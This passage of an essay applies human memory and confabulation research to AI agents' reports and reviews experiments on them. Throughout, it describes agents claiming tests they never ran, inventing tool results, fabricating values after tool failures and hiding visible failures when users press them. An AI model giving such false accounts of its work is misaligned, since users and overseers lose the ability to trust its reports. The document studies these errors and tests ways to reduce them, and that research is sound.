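The largest group, 40% of the total, were what Reason called storage failures, in which people forgot or misremembered what they had intended or already done. One volunteer started pouring a second kettle of boiling water into a pot of tea, with no memory of having just made it. Another 20% happened when people didn't pay attention at a point where one routine branches into another. A man who meant to get his car out stopped on the back porch to put on his gardening boots and jacket. In a further 18%, people added, left out or reordered steps in a routine. The rest included confusing similar objects and mixing up two actions, such as throwing away a sweet and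 putting the wrapper in one's mouth.

In his 1990 book *Human Error*, Reason explained how people lose their place in a routine. Someone making tea can do most of it without thinking. If she suddenly wonders how far she has got, she may think she is further along than she is and skip a step, such as switching on the kettle. She may also think she is less far along and repeat a step.

Interruptions can have a similar effect. In one of Reason's examples, someone waiting for the kettle to boil noticed that the tea caddy was empty, refilled it from a new packet, and then poured boiling water into a teapot with no tea in it. Reason suggested that people sometimes count what they do during an interruption as the next step of the routine. Here the interruption also involved handling tea, which may have made it easier to confuse with putting tea in the pot.

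The diaries probably undercount the failures of output monitoring in which people skip a step because they believe they have already done it. The tea-maker discovers her mistake as soon as she pours, but a person who wrongly believes she has taken a pill may never find out, so she has nothing to write down. A volunteer who has trouble remembering what she has done may also forget to record the slips she does notice.

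Diaries like these and case reports on patients are useful for showing what forms errors take and the conditions in which they arise. Researchers would probably not have discovered in a laboratory that someone might refill a tea caddy instead of putting tea in the pot. But a diary does not record how many times the diarist made tea correctly, so the 40% is a share of reported slips, not a measure of how often people made them. A diary also can't establish what caused a slip. Interruptions might be common in the diaries because they cause slips, because people are often interrupted, or because an interruption makes a slip easier to remember and explain. Case reports also tend to overrepresent striking patients, because doctors are more likely to write them up than ordinary ones.

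### Checking again

Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder repeatedly check whether they have done something and still don't feel certain. Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt suspected that the checking itself contributed to this doubt, though poor memory might seem the obvious explanation. They tested this in *Repeated Checking Causes Memory Distrust* (2003).

Healthy volunteers used a computer animation of a gas stove, turning some of its rings on and off and then checking them. One group then did this 20 more times, while a second group repeatedly switched and checked virtual light bulbs instead. Both groups then used the stove once more and were asked which rings they had just checked. The two groups' answers were about as accurate as each other's, but those who had checked the stove repeatedly said their memory of the last check was less vivid and detailed, and they trusted it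 less.

Van den Hout and Kindt's explanation is that as a task becomes familiar, people take in fewer of the sights and sounds that reality monitoring depends on. The volunteers could evidently still answer correctly without much of this detail, but they no longer felt sure. Confabulating patients often have the reverse problem and can be so sure of a false memory that they walk out of a ward because of it.

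The experiment compared two groups who differed in what they had repeatedly checked, so it supports a causal conclusion that a diary could not. It did not test whether people confuse checking a stove with thinking of checking it, and its participants had no reason to fear a fire because the stove was animated. The woman on her way to the station could find out whether she locked the door today by going back once. If she made a habit of going back, she would probably find it harder to feel sure that she had checked.

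## What the human findings predict for agents

The woman on her way to the station would have to walk home to check her door, but an agent usually has the record of its session in its prompt when it writes its report. Whether that record protects it from her kind of mistake depends on how a language model writes a report and on what it has in place of the cues that people use.

### How a model composes a report

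A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives each possible next token a probability, based on its context (all the text that the software has sent it) and on the part of the report it has already written. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, and the process repeats. If *C* is the context and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the tokens of the report, then

P(report | *C*) = P(*w*₁ | *C*) × P(*w*₂ | *C*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *C*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

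The plan, the tool calls and their results are all text in *C*. Bolin explains that in Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A plan from the start of a session is therefore still there word for word at the end, unless the software has shortened the record.

In the invented session in which the agent skipped the tests, three things make "ran the tests" a likely phrase in its report: the plan lists that step, the model learned in training that programmers usually test a change before committing it, and the tests come next in the plan after "read" and "edited". The only evidence against the phrase is the absence of a test command between the edit and the commit, which a reader has to notice. People have similar difficulty with absences, and detect deleted details less well than added ones.

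The basic loop doesn't require the model to check a sentence against the log before sending it, although the model may do so in its reasoning, and a user can ask it to. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, distinguishes what influences an agent's output from what supports it. The plan can influence the sentence about the tests, but only a test command and its output can support it.

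### From memory cues to transcript cues

The table lists the nearest thing an agent has to each of the cues by which people judge where a memory came from.

| Cue in human memory | Nearest counterpart in a transcript | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory detail, such as the key sticking | Tool results, such as a count of passed tests | Some commands print nothing when they succeed |
| Time and place | An item's position, and the identifier linking a result to its call | Exact for as long as the item remains |
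| Traces of mental effort | The model's reasoning and planning text | Labelled as the model's own, but software may delete it |
| The feel of the movement | None | The agent's call is text, like its plan |
| Knowledge of what usually happens | Patterns learned in training | Drawn largely from other people's work |

Some of these differences should make agents more accurate than people. An agent's transcript is verbatim and does not fade, so delay alone does not reduce accuracy. The transcript also labels where each call and result came from. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* that language models lack robust source tracking because they produce text without any record of where it came from. That is a fair description of a chatbot answering from what it learned in training, but it does not apply to an agent's calls and results.

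If agents falsely claim to have done things because they have lost information, such claims should be rare in short sessions whose whole record is still in the prompt. If they are common there, either agents fail to use the evidence they have or the cause has nothing to do with memory. The first is a real possibility, since the models that Ranjan and colleagues tested misjudged the source of words that were still in the conversation.

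Other differences should make agents less accurate than people. Physical movement helps people keep track of what they have done, but an agent's plan to run the tests and its command to run them are both text that it wrote, sometimes in nearly the same words. Only the label and the result distinguish the command from the plan. A person also knows from experience how often she locks her door, while a model's sense of what usually happens comes largely from what other people have written about their work, and those people may run tests more often than the agent does.

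Software can also remove parts of the record. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that developers can switch on for its Claude models. By default, once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens, the feature replaces the oldest tool results with a placeholder, keeping the three most recent tool calls and their results. The older calls stay visible, so an agent could see that it had run the tests but not whether they passed. It can at least see from the placeholder that something is missing, whereas people often don't know what they have forgotten. Other settings also delete the details of the calls or the model's earlier reasoning, and some systems replace the whole history with a summary written by the model. The developer's software keeps the full history, so a user may be able to check a claim that the agent no longer can.

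### Seven predictions

The table below lists predictions about agents based on the human findings, and its last column gives the basis for each prediction. "Theory" means the prediction should hold for any system that infers sources from features of its information and fills gaps with general knowledge. "Analogy" means only that something similar happens in people.

| Human finding | Expected error in agents | What would count against it | Basis |
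|---|---|---|---|
| People fill in typical steps of a routine | Agents falsely claim usual steps, such as running tests, more often than unusual ones | Agents that skip an unusual step falsely claim it just as often | Theory |
| Imagining an action repeatedly makes people likelier to say they did it | Restating a plan increases false claims | The rate stays the same however often the plan appears | Analogy |
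| People confuse sources when a memory lacks the details that distinguish them | False claims increase when the plan stays in the context and the results do not | Removing the results makes no difference | Theory |
| People confuse their own actions with ones they watched | Agents report other agents' work as their own | Agents assign the work correctly even when its source is easy to confuse | Theory for confusion in both directions, analogy for a bias towards oneself |
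| People make fewer errors when a question directs them to the source | Asking for the source of each claim reduces false claims | False claims do not fall, or true claims fall just as much | Theory |
| People can be sure of false memories | Agents state false claims as confidently as true ones | Confidence is reliably lower for false claims | Analogy |
| People's accounts make their actions look more planned than they were | Reports lean towards the plan most where the agent dropped it | Agents claim a skipped step no more often when they have dropped more of the plan | Analogy |

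An agent restating a plan is only loosely like a person imagining an action. Someone who imagines breaking a toothpick may imagine the snap, which makes the memory more like a memory of actually breaking one. An agent that repeats "run the tests" adds another copy of the same words, still labelled as a plan. Source monitoring theory would predict more errors if the restated plan looked like a result, for example because it included the output the agent expected.

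The theory predicts that an agent will confuse its own work with another agent's when the two look alike, which they often will if both agents run on the same model. It gives no reason to expect more errors in one direction than the other, and Neszmélyi and Pfister found about as many in each direction in people. If agents regularly claimed other agents' work but never credited their own to others, source confusion would be a poor explanation for their errors.

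The human evidence on confidence does not fully support the prediction drawn from it. Ranjan and colleagues cite a study in which people judging the source of words they had imagined were as certain when wrong as when right. But Roediger and McDermott's students were sure of fewer of the false words than of the real ones, so their confidence partly tracked accuracy. An agent's confident tone may also reflect only how models learn to write reports.

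Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich took the last prediction from Lucy Suchman, not from memory research. In a 1987 book, she argued that plans are resources for action rather than controls on it, and that people largely reconstruct the appearance of having followed a plan after they act. Memory theory predicts something slightly different. An agent that always filled gaps from its plan would make no visible mistake when it had followed the plan, just as a patient who reports his usual routine is right if he still lives at home. Errors would appear where the agent had dropped the plan, even if it always relied on the plan to the same degree when reporting.

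Checking any of these predictions requires rates rather than counts. Most programming sessions involve tests, so a count would probably find many false claims about running them even if agents were no more likely to invent a test run than any other step. A fair comparison would look only at steps that agents skipped and measure how often they claimed to have done each kind.

### Applying them to the five-step session

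In the invented session, running the tests was both in the plan and part of the usual routine. An experimenter could separate the effects of plan and routine by writing four versions of the transcript up to the last message and having a model produce only the report. In two versions the agent skips the tests, and the plan mentions them in only one. In the other two it skips something few programmers would do, such as copying the old time limit into a separate text file, and again the plan mentions this step in only one.

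If models mistake plans for completed actions, they should claim to have done a skipped step more often when the plan mentions it, even if the step is unusual. If they fill gaps from the usual routine, they should claim to have done a skipped routine step, such as running tests, more often than a skipped unusual one, such as writing a text file, even when the plan mentions neither. Both effects could occur together.

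To test the effect of repetition, the experimenter could add a plan update after every step, so that "run the tests" appears five times instead of once. Each update would have to list the tests as not yet run, because if one wrongly marked them as done, the agent's report might just be copying that error.

Anthropic's default settings would hardly affect this session, because with only four calls it would probably stay well below the 100,000-token limit. Even above that limit, the software would clear only the result of reading the configuration, and the context would still show that no call ran the tests. A proper experiment would remove the calls and results but leave the plan. It would also need a control that removes the same amount of irrelevant text, because shortening the context might itself change the report.

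An agent that mistakes another agent's work for its own can mislead the user about how good the evidence is, even if the other agent did the work. Suppose a helper agent tells the main agent that the tests passed, and the main agent reports, "I ran the tests and they passed". This looks like a first-hand account, but the main agent has only the helper's word that anyone ran the tests.

To test the effect of asking for sources, a user could tell the agent to quote the command behind each line of its report. The agent would find a command for four of the lines but none for the line about the tests. It might invent one, but a program could check for that by searching the log. In its guide to prompting Claude Fable 5, Anthropic recommends a similar instruction, to check each claim against a tool result before reporting progress, and reports that this nearly eliminated made-up status reports in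 its own testing. The recommended wording also tells the model to admit skipped steps and failed tests, so it may work by asking for candour rather than for sources. Comparing it with an instruction that asks only for candour would help to separate the two effects.

Testing the prediction about confidence requires many sessions. The experimenter could ask the agent how sure it is of each line in its report, then check whether it tends to be less sure of the false ones.

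Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich devised a score for the prediction about dropped plans. It is the share of the report's actions that appear in the same order in the plan, minus the share that appear in the same order in the log. In the invented session, all five reported actions are in the plan and four are in the log, so the score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. An honest report of the four completed steps would score 1 − 1 = 0.

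The score has two weaknesses as a test of the prediction. If the agent carries out every planned step in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the score cannot be positive. Some tendency for the score to rise with departures from the plan is therefore built in. The score also groups actions into six broad types, and running tests is in the same type as running other commands. If the agent had run an unrelated command instead of the tests, the score would be zero, but the claim would be just as false. A more direct test would record, for each skipped step, whether the report claims it was done.

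### Is "confabulation" the right word?

Psychology has also supplied much of the vocabulary for language models' mistakes. The usual word is "hallucination", but Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus and that models perceive nothing. They prefer "confabulation", which does not imply that a model is conscious. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that this word is more considerate of people with mental illness and does not suggest malice. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to a medical journal, also defends "confabulation" as the better of the two borrowed terms.

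Calling language models' errors "confabulation" can imply a theory of what causes them. Smith and colleagues go on to compare the models to the brain's left hemisphere when a damaged right hemisphere no longer restrains it. But as we saw, damage to more than 20 brain areas can lead to confabulation, so the word gives little support to that comparison.

AI researchers also use "confabulation" in conflicting technical senses. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves it for wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines which of the likely tokens the software picks. For example, a model may sometimes name the right target for a cancer drug and sometimes a wrong one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the word for wrong answers that persist however the model is run. If a model wrote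 the final report of the invented session ten times and claimed to have run the tests in only three, that claim could be a confabulation only in the first sense, whereas a claim that appeared every time, whatever the settings, would be one only in the second.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* also uses a separate term, "semantic illusion", for errors that occur even though the relevant information is available. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people tend to answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. An agent that misreports its tests while the whole transcript is in its prompt seems more like these people than like a patient with a memory gap. However, De Boer and colleagues give the Moses question as an example of confabulation.

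In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) study agents that write notes about their failures and reuse them on the next attempt. They describe "memory confabulation" as a failure of reality monitoring, which is the definition nearest to the human research. In practice, they count a note as confabulated if it does not name the object that the task is about. This test catches an agent that kept writing about a tomato when its task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but it would also catch an accurate note that did not mention the mug.

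Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, make the most thorough case against calling these mistakes "confabulation". They argue that a metaphor should help people understand an unfamiliar thing through a familiar one, so it fails if the familiar thing is itself unclear or if the two are too unlike. They consider "confabulation" unclear because researchers have not agreed on a definition that covers all its uses. They think narrowing it to memory does not help, because a person who confabulates a memory seems to remember an event from their own past, and chatbots do not live through events they could later seem to remember. People also confabulate partly to make sense of things that matter to them, and Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence that chatbots do anything similar.

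One could raise the same objection to the word "memory". On this view, an agent with its transcript in its prompt is reading rather than remembering, and if it reports tests that never ran, it has either misread the transcript or made something up.

Pantsar and Fabry were writing about chatbots that answer questions about the world, and part of their argument does not apply to agents. An agent reports on particular events in its own session. For example, it either ran the tests or did not. An experimenter can add a test run to the transcript or remove one and see whether the agent's claim changes. This shows whether the report depends on the events, without having to settle whether the agent experienced them.

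The same experiment bears on whether a rival term, "bullshit," suits agents' reports. The philosophers who proposed the term for ChatGPT's output argue in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* that the model never tries to represent the world, even when its output is true. That description would fit an agent that wrote "ran the tests" whether or not it had run them. It would fit much less well if the agent usually made the claim when it had run the tests and left it out when it had not.

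This reply does not show that agents remember or believe anything. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that it is a mistake to conclude that a model merely shuffles symbols because it predicts the next token, and equally a mistake to treat it as a person-like subject with stable beliefs. De Boer and colleagues similarly find that human and machine confabulation are alike in observable behaviour, such as filling gaps and seeking coherence, but consider the underlying mechanisms fundamentally different. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) is more cautious and says only that models may show a "structural analog" of confabulation.

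The seven predictions concern the contents of transcripts and reports, so someone who rejects the terms "confabulation" and "memory" can still test them. The earlier objection that "confabulation" assumes no intent to deceive still stands. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* avoids this problem by setting aside cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward, even though the resulting sentence may look the same as a confabulated one.

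## Controlled tests of source confusion in language models

When an agent reports that it ran the tests but its transcript contains no test run, it may have misread the transcript, filled in a usual step, or written the kind of report that training rewarded. Researchers can rule out some of these explanations in experiments, where they control what the model sees. They have given models versions of psychologists' memory tests and deliberately broken agents' tools to see what the agents report.

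### A reality monitoring test

Ranjan and colleagues ran the experiment closest to Johnson and Raye's question. They tested four versions of Google's Gemma 3 and two of Meta's Llama models, all open-weight. On each trial, the model received either two words or one word and a blank. It had to copy the second word if there was one, and otherwise generate a word to fill the blank. It also rated how closely the two words were related, labeled the second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own), and gave its confidence from 1 to 6.

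In the first experiment, the models judged each pair straight away. They correctly identified all 1,728 words they had made up, but this was easy because the blank was still nearby in the prompt. They did worse on supplied words, mainly because they often failed to copy them. The smallest model, Gemma 3 12B, wrote a different word in 63% of its supplied trials when it had to do all four tasks in one response. Calling that word "internal" was scored as an error, even though the model had made it up. Gemma gave the right source for all 53 words it copied correctly.

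Spreading the four tasks over four messages made this model better at copying words but worse at identifying their sources. It copied 129 of 144 words correctly and gave the right source for 54% of them, barely better than guessing.

The second experiment added a delay. The model completed 10 or 20 pairs and then, in the same conversation, answered a question about each one. The question showed only the first word of the pair and asked where the second had come from. In some runs, each new message also stated whether the model's previous response was right. Ranjan and colleagues collected 72,000 of these delayed judgments.

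| When the models judged the source | Correct for supplied words | Correct for own words |
|---|---|---|
| Straight away | About half to 100%, depending on the model | 100% |
| After the block, without feedback | 76% | 38% |
| After the block, with feedback | 57% | 57% |

A person taking this test has to rely on memory, but the models should still have had every pair in their prompts, so they could have answered by checking which pairs had a blank.

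### A habit of answering "supplied"

Ranjan and colleagues think the better score for supplied words fits Johnson and Raye's model, in which memories of outside events contain more perceptual detail. But a preference for the answer "supplied" would produce the same pattern. Without feedback, the language models answered "supplied" for 76.3% of the supplied words and 61.5% of their own. Subtracting the second rate from the first, as in the guessing model for people, leaves about 15 percentage points of real discrimination. A language model that answered "supplied" at random 69% of the time would have been right about 69% of the supplied words and 31% of its own, not far from the actual 76.3% and 38.5%.

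One model may account for most of those 15 points. Ranjan and colleagues also measured discrimination using *d*′, which is zero for a model that can't tell the sources apart, whichever answer it prefers. In runs with ten questions, the highest possible score is about 2.8. Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.0, while most of the others scored about zero. If one model were perfect and the other five guessed, the average difference would be about 17 points. At the other extreme, one version of Gemma 3 27B misattributed all of its own words in 376 of its 400 runs without feedback.

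People also lean towards outside sources, and the models may do so for a similar reason, but the wording of the test suggests a simpler explanation. Each question showed a word that the experimenters had supplied, so a model that judged this word instead of its missing partner would always answer "supplied". A preference for the first option listed is less likely, because swapping the options did not affect accuracy.

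It is also unclear whether the earlier pairs were still in the models' context. Ranjan and colleagues used the default maximum context length in Ollama, the program that ran the models. They report neither that limit nor a check that the whole conversation fitted within it. If Ollama dropped the first messages, the models' answers about those pairs were guesses.

Two results suggest that this wasn't the whole problem. Doubling the number of pairs reduced accuracy only slightly, and Llama 3.3 did well in the same conversations, even when feedback made them longer. But the other models may have had different limits. Asking each model to repeat the second word before judging its source would have shown whether it still had access to the pair.

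If the pairs were visible, the models probably had little trouble retrieving the words. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tests to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models had near-perfect scores, and even the small ones could repeat 20 digits, while people averaged about seven. None of the tests required identifying where an item had come from, so a model could do well on all of them and still misjudge sources.

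The same study is relevant to agents whose software replaces the transcript with a summary. When the models had to answer from at most four short notes they had written themselves, their scores became much more like people's. The notes had little effect on some combinations of model and test. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, answered questions about a Wikipedia passage much the same way with or without them.

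The models Ranjan and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025 and are much weaker than the models behind current agents. Since Llama 3.3 70B already did far better than the others, current models might make few errors on the test. Making up a word also leaves less evidence than running a command. The only sign that a word was the model's own was a blank in an earlier message, whereas a tool call has a label and usually a result. On the other hand, agents often make hundreds of calls, while the longest of these tests had only 20 pairs.

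### Feedback and confidence

On average, feedback made the models less inclined to answer "supplied" but no better at telling the sources apart. Accuracy became equal for the two kinds of word, at 57% each, but the gap between the rates of correct and false "supplied" answers hardly changed, going from 15 points to 13.

This is surprising because the feedback also added labels to the conversation. In the examples Ranjan and colleagues print, the feedback on a supplied pair identifies it as a "perceived" trial. The answer was therefore stated earlier in the conversation, but on average the feedback didn't help. This is a small piece of evidence that a model won't necessarily use the source of an item even when it is in the transcript.

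Results varied widely between models. In the ten-question runs, feedback raised Llama 3.3's *d*′ from 2.0 to 2.3, but Gemma 3 12B's fell to −0.95, which means it was wrong more often than chance. Guessing without any information should give a score of about zero, so Gemma was probably picking up something about the source and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. It may also have reacted to the feedback itself. For example, a model that repeats whichever answer was right last time does slightly worse than chance when half the words come from each source.

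The models' confidence was a poor guide to accuracy after the delay. When they judged pairs straight away, they tended to be more confident in their right answers. In the delayed test, their average confidence in right and wrong answers differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Confidence depended mostly on which model was answering. The most confident model was the version of Gemma 3 27B that had called nearly all of its own words "supplied".

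These results support the prediction that agents will be as confident in false claims as in true ones, at least for weak models. Llama 3.3's results were more complicated. With feedback, it judged sources better but tended to be less confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, partly because it was more confident about one source than about the other. For supplied words alone, its confidence became a better guide to accuracy.

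### How models recognise their own words

Other researchers have examined models' internal activity to learn how they judge whether words are their own. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers "prefilled" Claude Opus 4.1's responses, writing the first words on the model's behalf, with an out-of-place word. They then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. By default, the model called the word an accident. But when the researchers added a representation of that word to the model's internal activity at an earlier point, the model tended to claim that it had used the word on purpose.

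*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which researchers let a model choose its own topic in response to an open-ended prompt. They then replaced the model's internal record of that prompt with the record of a prompt about a particular topic, such as haggis. The model then reported that someone else had written the start of its answer, although it had written the text itself. The researchers could also cause the opposite error, in which a model accepted prefilled text as its own, by making the internal record match that text.

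In both experiments, the models seem to have inferred the source of the words by comparing them with a stored trace of what they had been about to say. Johnson and Raye describe people making a similar inference from evidence. Changing the evidence produced errors in the expected direction. These findings are the best support in this section for a shared mechanism, in the broad sense that both people and models infer sources from cues.

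Neither experiment involved tools, so extending the idea to agents takes a further step. When a model writes its report, a trace of having intended to write "ran the tests" might make those words look right to it. But a match between intention and words only helps the model judge who chose the words, not whether a command ran.

The way researchers ask about tampering also matters. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models tend to say "yes" when asked whether they noticed a change. The benchmark therefore alters a model's answer and checks whether the model mentions the change unprompted.

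### Word lists and mixed-up pairs

Two groups have tried Roediger and McDermott's word lists on language models. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, showed 12 lists to six open-weight models and then asked whether each of 168 words had been on them. People in an earlier study of these lists had accepted 70% of the related words that were missing from them, such as "sleep". The three largest models accepted about 1% of these words or none. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 7% and Gemma 2 9B accepted 20%. Qwen2 7B accepted 32%, but it also accepted 33% of words unrelated to the lists, so it seems to have tended to say yes in general.

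*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) reports a weak effect in GPT-4.1. The model recognised every word from the lists and accepted 11% of the missing words, compared with 5% of other new words. Two small open-weight models rejected every missing word. The lists create strong false memories in people but barely affect most models, probably because the whole list is still in the prompt.

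Cao and colleagues got a very different result when they recombined familiar items. GPT-4.1 studied made-up objects paired with made-up locations. It then answered questions about 1,960 pairs in one long conversation. Half the pairs were real, and half matched studied objects with the wrong locations. The model accepted 13% of the false pairs in the first 280 questions and 65% in the last 280. It accepted nearly all the real pairs throughout.

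So the model still recognized the real pairs but had become much worse at rejecting false ones made of familiar parts. An agent that edits one file and tests another could make a similar error by reporting that it tested the file it edited. The experiment can't show whether the conversation's length caused the decline, because later questions also came after many others that mentioned the same objects and locations.

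Stories about routines, like those of Bower and colleagues, would test more directly whether models fill in missing steps, but nobody seems to have tried this with current models.

### Answers written before the action runs

In the experiments described so far, the models judged words. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) studied agents that reported results from tools they had never run. It tested 13 models on tasks with simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping. The agents wrote their tool requests as ordinary text after "Action:", rather than as the structured tool calls described earlier, and wrote their closing message after "Final Answer:".

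Suppose that a user asks one of these agents for the weather in Mumbai. A false report can come about in five steps:

1. The model writes an action line that names the weather tool and the city.
2. The software does not stop it there, so the model continues writing.
3. A result usually follows a request, so the model writes a final answer with a plausible temperature.
4. The software looks through the whole output, finds a final answer, and ends the session without running the tool.
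5. The user receives a temperature that no tool returned.

Gurram examined 469 sessions in which a proprietary model made no tool call. In 462 of them, the model had written an action and a final answer in the same output. Some of these answers contained only a placeholder or a statement of what the agent would do, so not all were false reports. GPT-4.1-mini judged that the answers in 272 of the 469 sessions asserted a result that only a tool could have provided. Gurram treats these judgments as provisional until people have checked them.

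He attributes the errors to both the model and the software. With the same software, GPT-4o made a tool call in every session, while Gemini 2.0 Flash made none in 190 of 200. Qwen2.5 14B made a tool call in 61% of sessions with this software and in 93.5% with structured tool calls, so the software also matters. Stopping the model after each action line would prevent many of these errors, as would rejecting any final answer that follows an action the software has not run.

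Gurram tested models that were already old when he published his results, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Current agents mostly use structured calls, which prevent them from inventing results in this way. His percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often today's agents invent results.

The mechanism is still informative because memory plays almost no part in it. The report immediately follows the request, and the model has no earlier result to confuse with anything. It writes what usually follows a weather request. This resembles filling in a step from a script more than mistaking a planned action for a completed one, although the model did write the request and would have had a real result if the software had stopped its output in time. The explanation also does not require that training rewarded false reports.

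People who judge agents by their answers can easily miss such cases. Gurram compared a simple text-matching score with a check of which tools each agent had run and what they returned. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63% on text matching and 6% on the tool check. Three human annotators also accepted several plausible answers from agents that had run no tool, because they saw only a description of the task and not the correct result.

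In another experiment, Gurram had the software change one detail of an agent's first tool call after the agent had written it. An agent that asked for the weather in London, for example, might receive the weather in Manchester. In 376 comparisons where the changed call ran without technical errors, the share of wrong outcomes rose from 26% to 71%. It was rare for an agent to notice the problem and repeat the call.

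This is a little like choice blindness, in which people explain why they chose a photograph they had rejected. In both cases the experimenter supplies false evidence about what the person or agent did. The agents' errors are therefore about what a call returned, and don't show that the agents confused planning a call with making it.

### When a tool returns nothing usable

An agent can also run a tool and get nothing useful back. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 1,024 such cases. Each case is a request for an exact value from a fictional system, such as an account balance or a product's stock level. The software makes the model call the right tool, but the tool never returns a usable value.

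The main results cover the 688 cases in which the tool was supposed to provide the requested value. In the other 336, a model could truthfully refuse by saying that the tool didn't offer that information. With a prompt like those that companies give their agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave what Sethi and colleagues call a dishonest response in 97 of the 688 cases (14.10%). In 96 of these, it presented a value that the tool's result could not support, and in the other it gave a false reason for withholding one.

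"Dishonest" is a strong word here because the experiment doesn't reveal intent. The category also includes responses that only pass on unusable content, such as telling the user that an account balance is "#Zx!!", which is a bad answer but differs from inventing a number.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| A placeholder reading "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
| Garbled text | 23.3% |
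| Out-of-date or unavailable data | 18.6% |
| Data without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| A result cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| An error message | 0% |

The model never misreported a failure that came with an error message. It made most of its errors when the tool reported success but returned something else in place of the value. It did much better when the value was visibly missing. Similarly, viewers of Gerrie's sandwich film noticed missing parts more easily when the gap was obvious. But those viewers were remembering a film, while the model had the tool's result in its prompt.

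Sethi and colleagues then added a prompt instruction telling the model to write a line before answering that gave the retrieval status as "OK" or "FAILED". The instruction also listed what counts as failure, including empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. The share of dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. The model did better on 92 cases and worse on one.

Asking the model to check the tool's result also helped, but less. One instruction to do so reduced the rate to 6.54%, and another, which replaced the original advice to rely on the tool, reduced it to 4.51%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the main benefit came from giving the model a named alternative to answering. The status line also helped with the standard prompts of three widely used agent frameworks, though the effect was smaller. With CrewAI's prompt, the rate fell from 28% to 6%.

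Lindsay and Johnson found that people also make fewer false claims when a question directs them to the source of a memory. The "FAILED" option lets a model answer without giving a value, much as the extra options on a source test give people other answers to choose from.

Otherwise the parallel is loose. People answer a source question by searching their memory, while the status line concerns a result that is still in the prompt. The instruction also describes what failure looks like, which makes it more like the advice that Thomas and Bulevich gave before their test. It may also work because models choose each word based on the preceding text, so writing "FAILED" makes an invented balance less likely to follow.

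The more serious limitation is that every tool in the experiment failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. To show that the status line improves a model's judgment, researchers would also have to include tools that worked and check that the model still reported their results.

The main model dates from 2025, and a larger Gemini model graded its responses. Sethi and colleagues checked the grading against one person's labels for 30 responses. They found the same kind of failure in three other models, more often in the smaller ones.

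### Visible failures and insistent users

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on failures plainly visible to the models. Each of the 100 tasks combined a user's request with a record of a tool failure, such as a crashed test run or a missing attachment. Six models responded to each task twice under each of three instructions, and people graded all 3,600 responses.

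The first instruction only asked for an accurate and helpful answer. The second also told the model not to claim anything it hadn't observed or done, and to disclose the problem. The third, which Zhu and colleagues call an evidence contract, required a response in four parts: status, evidence, limitation and next action. The table shows how often each model claimed success without support.

| Model | Basic instruction | Told to be candid | Evidence contract |
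|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| All six | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

These rates seem to conflict with Sethi and colleagues' finding that models report visible errors honestly. The users' requests explain most of the difference. In 20 of the tasks, the user insisted that the model choose an answer, and in another 20 the user pressed it to conceal the failure. Zhu and colleagues break down the rates by type of request for Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron and GPT-5.6 Terra. Under the basic instruction, these three models made false claims in 85% of responses when the user demanded a choice. The three models' overall average implies a rate of roughly half when the user wanted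 the failure concealed. The rate was close to zero when the request was neutral or urgent, or only hinted at an expected answer.

Source confusion is a poor explanation for this pattern. The prompt included the failure whatever the user wanted, so a model that misread it should also have made errors when the request was neutral. The models more likely gave users what they asked for. The grading rules also counted an unsupported choice as an error when the user had demanded a choice, so some of these responses may have been requested guesses. However, each type of request came with different tasks, so the tasks may account for part of the difference.

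The three instructions come close to the comparison suggested earlier between asking an agent for candour and asking it for evidence. Asking for candour alone was nearly enough for Claude Sonnet 5, but it helped Nemotron and Ministral much less, and they needed the four-part format. That format also has places to admit a limitation and suggest a next step, so its success can't be credited to the request for evidence alone.

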